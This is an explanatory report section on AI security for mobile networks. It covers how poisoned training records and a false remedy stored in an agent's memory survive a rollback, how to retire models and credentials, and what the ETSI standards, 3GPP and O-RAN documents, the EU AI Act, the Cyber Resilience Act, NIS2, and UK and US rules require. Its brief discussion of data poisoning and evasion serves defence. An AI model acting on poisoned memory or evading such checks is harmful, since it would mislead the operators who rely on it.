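As with the poisoned steering model, restoring an earlier version doesn't help for long if the altered records remain. Suppose a forecasting model retrains every night on the last 30 days of records, and an attacker altered those from 1 to 10 September. The operator discovers this on 20 September and restores the model from 31 August. That night's retraining uses all ten days of altered records, and the poisoned behaviour may be back by morning. Unless someone removes the altered records or stops the retraining, some of them will stay in the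 training window until about 10 October.

A language-model agent can have the same problem without retraining. If a false remedy is still in its memory or in a stored procedure, the restored agent will retrieve it again. Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks* repeats advice from OWASP, a software security organisation, not to feed an agent's own output automatically back into its trusted memory. Operators who follow this advice before an attack have fewer places to clean up afterwards.

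### Retiring models, data and credentials

When a new model replaces the energy agent's old one, the old version may still have a working account, copies on several servers and a collection of subscribers' records. The operator should revoke the credentials first, because an attacker can use a forgotten account immediately. These include the agent's keys for outside services and any tokens it passed to other agents. Booth and colleagues list SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across several systems, as one possible way to revoke agents' identities. The operator can then compare the registry with the agents that are running to check whether it missed any.

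A retired model still needs protection, because privacy attacks work on it just as they do on a live one, and an attacker could use it to practise evading a similar successor. Deleting the main file leaves copies in backups and test systems, as well as versions converted for particular equipment. If the operator encrypted every stored copy with a key used for nothing else, destroying that key makes them all unreadable. Unencrypted copies and models that customers have extracted from their phones remain usable.

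The operator may still need the previous version for a rollback or an investigation. It can keep one encrypted copy offline with a fixed deletion date, for example 90 days after the replacement, and extend the date only if an investigation is under way. It should treat the training data the same way, including extracts that staff made for experiments and customers' words in the agent's memory. The operator should keep a record of what was deleted, when and by whom, without including the deleted data.

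## What standards and law require

Documents on AI security differ in legal force. In a study, a standards body examines threats and possible countermeasures without requiring anything. A voluntary standard contains requirements, but they bind a company only if it claims to meet them or accepts them in a contract. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator can fine those who break it. In December 2026, the most detailed rules for AI in networks were voluntary, and the binding rules mostly concerned network security in general.

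### ETSI's baseline standard

The main voluntary standard is EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It covers AI systems in any industry, except those that academics build only for research. It began as a technical specification in April 2025. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries took part in the consultation that turned it into a European Standard.

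ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Network operators did not have to do anything by that deadline.

The standard divides 13 principles among five phases of the AI lifecycle.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
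| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

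Each principle contains provisions, most of which name who has to act. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator maintains the model or system, or deploys it in its own infrastructure. A data custodian controls the data's permissions and integrity. One company can have all three roles, as a mobile operator does when it trains an NWDAF model on its own data lake.

Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company that claims to conform has to meet every "shall" that applies to it but can depart from a "should". For example, system operators "shall" log system and user actions and "should" analyse the logs for signs of poisoning or drift, so an operator that stored its logs and never read them would still meet the logging requirement.

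### Applying the standard to one NWDAF model

If a network operator buys an NWDAF model that predicts congestion and retrains it weekly on its own telemetry, the supplier is a developer. The network operator is the system operator, and it is also a developer because it adapts the model.

| Subject | What the standard contains | What it means for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The AI system shall have only the access to other systems that its function requires | The NWDAF can read load and session data but cannot change subscriber records |
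| Training | Developers shall use dedicated environments with technical separation and least privilege | Retraining runs on separate servers with separate accounts |
| Hashes | Developers shall release hashes of the components they supply | The operator can compare the file it received with the supplier's hash |
| Evaluation | Developers and system operators shall re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | The operator tests the model even if the supplier provides results |
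| Logs | System operators shall log actions and should analyse the logs | The operator records each retraining, replacement and request for a prediction |
| Recovery | Recovery plans shall cover attacks on AI; a known good state should be restorable | The operator keeps an earlier model, its settings and its data |
| Disposal | Whoever retires the system shall involve the data custodian and securely delete applicable data and settings | The data team finds and deletes the training extracts |

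Some of these provisions are hard to apply to a network. One requires training data to be present only in the training and development environments, unless it comes from public sources. But the NWDAF is trained on live telemetry, and the core's repository keeps the same records for everyday analytics. The operator can copy an extract to the training servers, but the originals stay in the live network. An assessor would probably have to treat the extract as the training data and the originals as operational records.

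The provision on hashes does not require a digital signature. A supplier could meet it by posting a hash on the download page, but an intruder might replace both the file and the hash. The operator also has a general duty to authenticate its assets, but the standard does not specify how.

The standard requires the operator to repeat its data checks whenever continuous learning changes the model. It only recommends new security testing, and only for "major" updates, a term it does not define. An operator that retrains weekly could treat every update as minor, even though a year of updates might produce a very different model.

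The standard is also ambiguous about subscribers. It requires system operators to tell end-users how their data will be used, but end-users are the people who use the AI system, here the operator's staff. Subscribers supply much of the data without using the model. Data protection law more clearly requires the operator to inform them.

### How much robustness is enough

The ETSI standard requires developers and system operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. It does not specify which attacks or how large a change to the input a system must withstand, or how much accuracy the model may lose. System operators choose their controls based partly on cost and their own tolerance for risk, and ETSI accepts that some additional risk will remain whatever they do.

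This makes the standard usable for both a hospital chatbot and a radio controller, but it also lets two companies with very different levels of protection claim conformity. Distillation, for example, protected a jamming detector in one O-RAN test but largely failed against a later attack. An operator that knew only the first result could have claimed in good faith that its detector withstood attacks.

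An operator can remove much of this uncertainty in its contract with the supplier. For example, it might require that the model lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy when an attacker who knows the defence changes each phone-reported value by up to 0.1. The supplier would then know what result the model has to achieve, and the operator would have grounds to reject a model that falls short.

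A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to make assessments more consistent. ETSI describes it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, a UK public-sector news site. The standard lists it only as an informative reference, so a company can conform without using it.

ETSI has previously paired a baseline standard with an assessment method for consumer devices such as smart speakers. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity office believes this method makes test results comparable. Checking a device for an easily guessed password is simple, but to compare two traffic-steering models, assessors would have to use the same attack, limits and measure of harm.

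A model that keeps learning can also change soon after it is assessed. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuing assessment of AI systems that change through retraining and updates. It covers quality, safety, security, transparency and governance, so it is much broader than EN 304 223. An operator could use the method to recheck each weekly version of the NWDAF model, but someone would still have to choose the pass mark.

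### The telecom documents

ETSI's telecom report, TR 104 051 of June 2025, is a study. It can make recommendations ("should") but not set requirements ("shall"), so a supplier cannot conform to it as it can to EN 304 223. ETSI expected to harmonise this work with 3GPP's, but the report lists three relevant 3GPP security studies only in its bibliography.

Those studies cover different parts of the network:

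- **TR 33.738** is about automation in the 5G core. 3GPP developed its subjects further in TS 33.501, its 5G security specification.
- **TR 33.877** is about AI in the radio access network. The AI framework there includes data from phones and base stations for energy saving, load balancing and handovers.
- **TR 33.898** is about AI services and applications that use 5G, including those outside the operator's core.

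3GPP sets requirements for products in its technical specifications, not its technical reports. Even a specification is voluntary until a law, licence or contract refers to it. In practice, operators buy equipment that follows the specifications because it would otherwise not work with other equipment. That equipment may not include optional security features, so the operator has to name the ones it wants.

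The O-RAN Alliance's security requirements are also available as an ETSI specification, which the online standards shop mystandards.biz lists as TS 104 104, published on 20 June 2025 and based on version 9.1 of the alliance's text. Separate documents contain the security tests and the threat analysis. The alliance's AI-specific advice, such as using differential privacy, is a list of recommended controls and sets no minimum level of robustness. A contract should name the version, since the alliance keeps adding requirements.

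ETSI has set further requirements for the computers that train and run models. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes TS 104 033, which prohibits remote access to root accounts, the accounts with full control of a machine. The specification also covers isolating users who share AI processors, recovering interrupted training, and keeping records of how developers built a model. It suits an operator's training servers and edge sites better than the general standard, but, like that standard, it is voluntary.

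### When the EU AI Act treats a network model as high-risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its main security requirements to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. A recital (part of the Act's explanatory introduction) refers to an EU directive on critical entities for the meaning of "critical digital infrastructure", and that directive covers providers of public electronic communications networks.

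A mobile network therefore falls within the category, but most models in it probably don't. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk. Under the 2024 text, a safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people's health, safety or property if it fails. According to the recital, safety components of infrastructure directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

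A model that detects overheating batteries at a core site, so that staff can prevent a fire, looks like a safety component. A traffic-steering model probably isn't one, because it improves service and doesn't directly protect anyone. An energy-saving agent that can switch off the only cell covering a village is harder to classify. It has no safety function, but its failure could stop someone from calling an ambulance. An operator can make the classification easier by giving the agent no control over such cells.

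The recital also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An intrusion detector would therefore not be high-risk on this ground, even though attackers have good reason to mislead it. The exclusion may not cover an NWDAF model that detects both hijacked phones and ordinary congestion, because it has more than one purpose, but the model would still have to be a safety component to be high-risk. The recital guides how courts interpret the Act but is not itself binding.

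### What Article 15 requires

Providers of high-risk systems have to give them an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle. Article 15 sets out what this involves:

1. The instructions state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.
2. The system is as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.
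3. If the system keeps learning, the provider reduces the risk that biased outputs return as training data and distort later versions.
4. The system resists attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, outputs or performance.
5. Where appropriate, its protections include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

The third duty is relevant to a steering model that learns from the results of its own decisions. The fifth covers most of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy for predictive models, but the word "appropriate" leaves the provider to decide how strong each measure has to be. For a large company, fines for breaking most of the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

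An operator that only uses a supplier's high-risk system is a deployer under the Act. It has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it substantially modifies the system, it can become the provider and take on the Article 15 duties. Operators that retrain a supplier's model should therefore agree with the supplier in advance which changes the supplier's assessment covers.

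### Standards that give legal protection

An official harmonised standard could make "appropriate" more precise. Once the EU refers to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators presume that it meets the duties the standard covers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that status alone doesn't create this presumption. The Estonian standards body's listing, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), gives "None" under directives or regulations. ETSI presents the standard as aligned with the AI Act and able to support its cybersecurity provisions. The standard may well help a provider prepare its evidence, but it is not a legal substitute for meeting Article 15.

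EN 18282 is a more direct candidate because European standards bodies are preparing it specifically for the cybersecurity of AI systems. BSI's *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a draft from 7 May 2026. Suppliers can use the draft to plan their tests, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026 and that it entered into force three days later. The duties now apply to Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical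 devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

These dates do not depend on when the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

A high-risk system put into service before the relevant date generally falls under the EU AI Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Weekly retraining changes a model's parameters but arguably not its design, so a model from 2026 might stay outside the rules for years. Replacing it with an agent that can change the network would be much more likely to count as a significant change. Keeping an insecure design just to preserve the exemption would be unwise, because other security laws still apply to the operator's network.

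Some AI Act duties already apply. Since February 2025, companies have had to take measures to improve AI literacy among staff who operate AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that affects customer-service chatbots. Neither duty requires testing against evasion or poisoning.

### Separate duties for suppliers and operators

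If attackers exploit a flaw in a supplier's xApp and disrupt service across a region, two other EU laws apply even when the xApp is not a high-risk AI system.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a supplier that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reporting duties also apply to products sold before that date. From 11 December 2027, suppliers also have to design products securely, handle vulnerabilities during a support period and supply security updates.

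An rApp that an operator writes only for its own network probably falls outside the law, because nobody places it on the market. The requirement to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities is difficult to apply to a commercial xApp, because no patch removes every input that misleads a model. Suppliers will need to show in their risk assessment which weaknesses matter in the product's intended use.

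*ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by August 2026 ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives 18 November as the publication date of the first supporting standard. If a high-risk AI system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its essential requirements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The supplier still has to meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness.

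NIS2, a 2022 directive applied through national law, requires operators to manage the security risks to their networks, including those from suppliers, and makes senior management responsible for approving the measures. For the regional disruption, the operator would have to send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. These requirements would apply whether the cause was a poisoned model, a stolen password or a bug.

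| Date | Duty | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | Deadline for EU countries to put NIS2 into national law | Governments; operators then follow the national law |
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy | Providers and deployers of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that a person is dealing with AI | Providers of chatbots and similar systems |
| 11 September 2026 | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Suppliers under the Cyber Resilience Act |
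| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems | Providers and deployers |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining Cyber Resilience Act duties | Mainly suppliers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I | Providers and deployers |

### The UK and the United States

The UK has no general equivalent of the AI Act. In January 2025, its government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity, which became a basis for EN 304 223. According to Wired-Gov, the government planned to update the code to match the finished standard.

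UK operators do have binding duties for their networks as a whole. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires them to identify and reduce the risk of security compromises, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10 per cent of turnover. Regulations from 2022 add duties on access, suppliers, monitoring, recovery and testing. They also bar providers from storing real-time network monitoring or analysis tools in listed countries, or allowing access to them from there. A network data analytics function (NWDAF) plausibly counts as such a tool, so this rule could limit where an operator runs it and who maintains it remotely.

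In the US, NIST's AI guidance is voluntary. It includes a general framework for managing AI risk and a draft profile that applies NIST's cybersecurity framework to AI. ETSI has mapped its standard to the profile, which should let an international supplier reuse some evidence. Following the standard or the profile does not prove compliance with US law.

In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required them to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed that they maintain cybersecurity plans. It withdrew the ruling and the proposal in November 2025. Section 222 of the Communications Act still requires carriers to protect customers' information, which can include the call and location records in a training set. Carriers also have to report large outages.

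A US carrier would therefore probably have to report the regional disruption as an outage if it was large enough. An attack that only made a steering model slightly worse, without exposing customer records or causing a major outage, might trigger neither duty.
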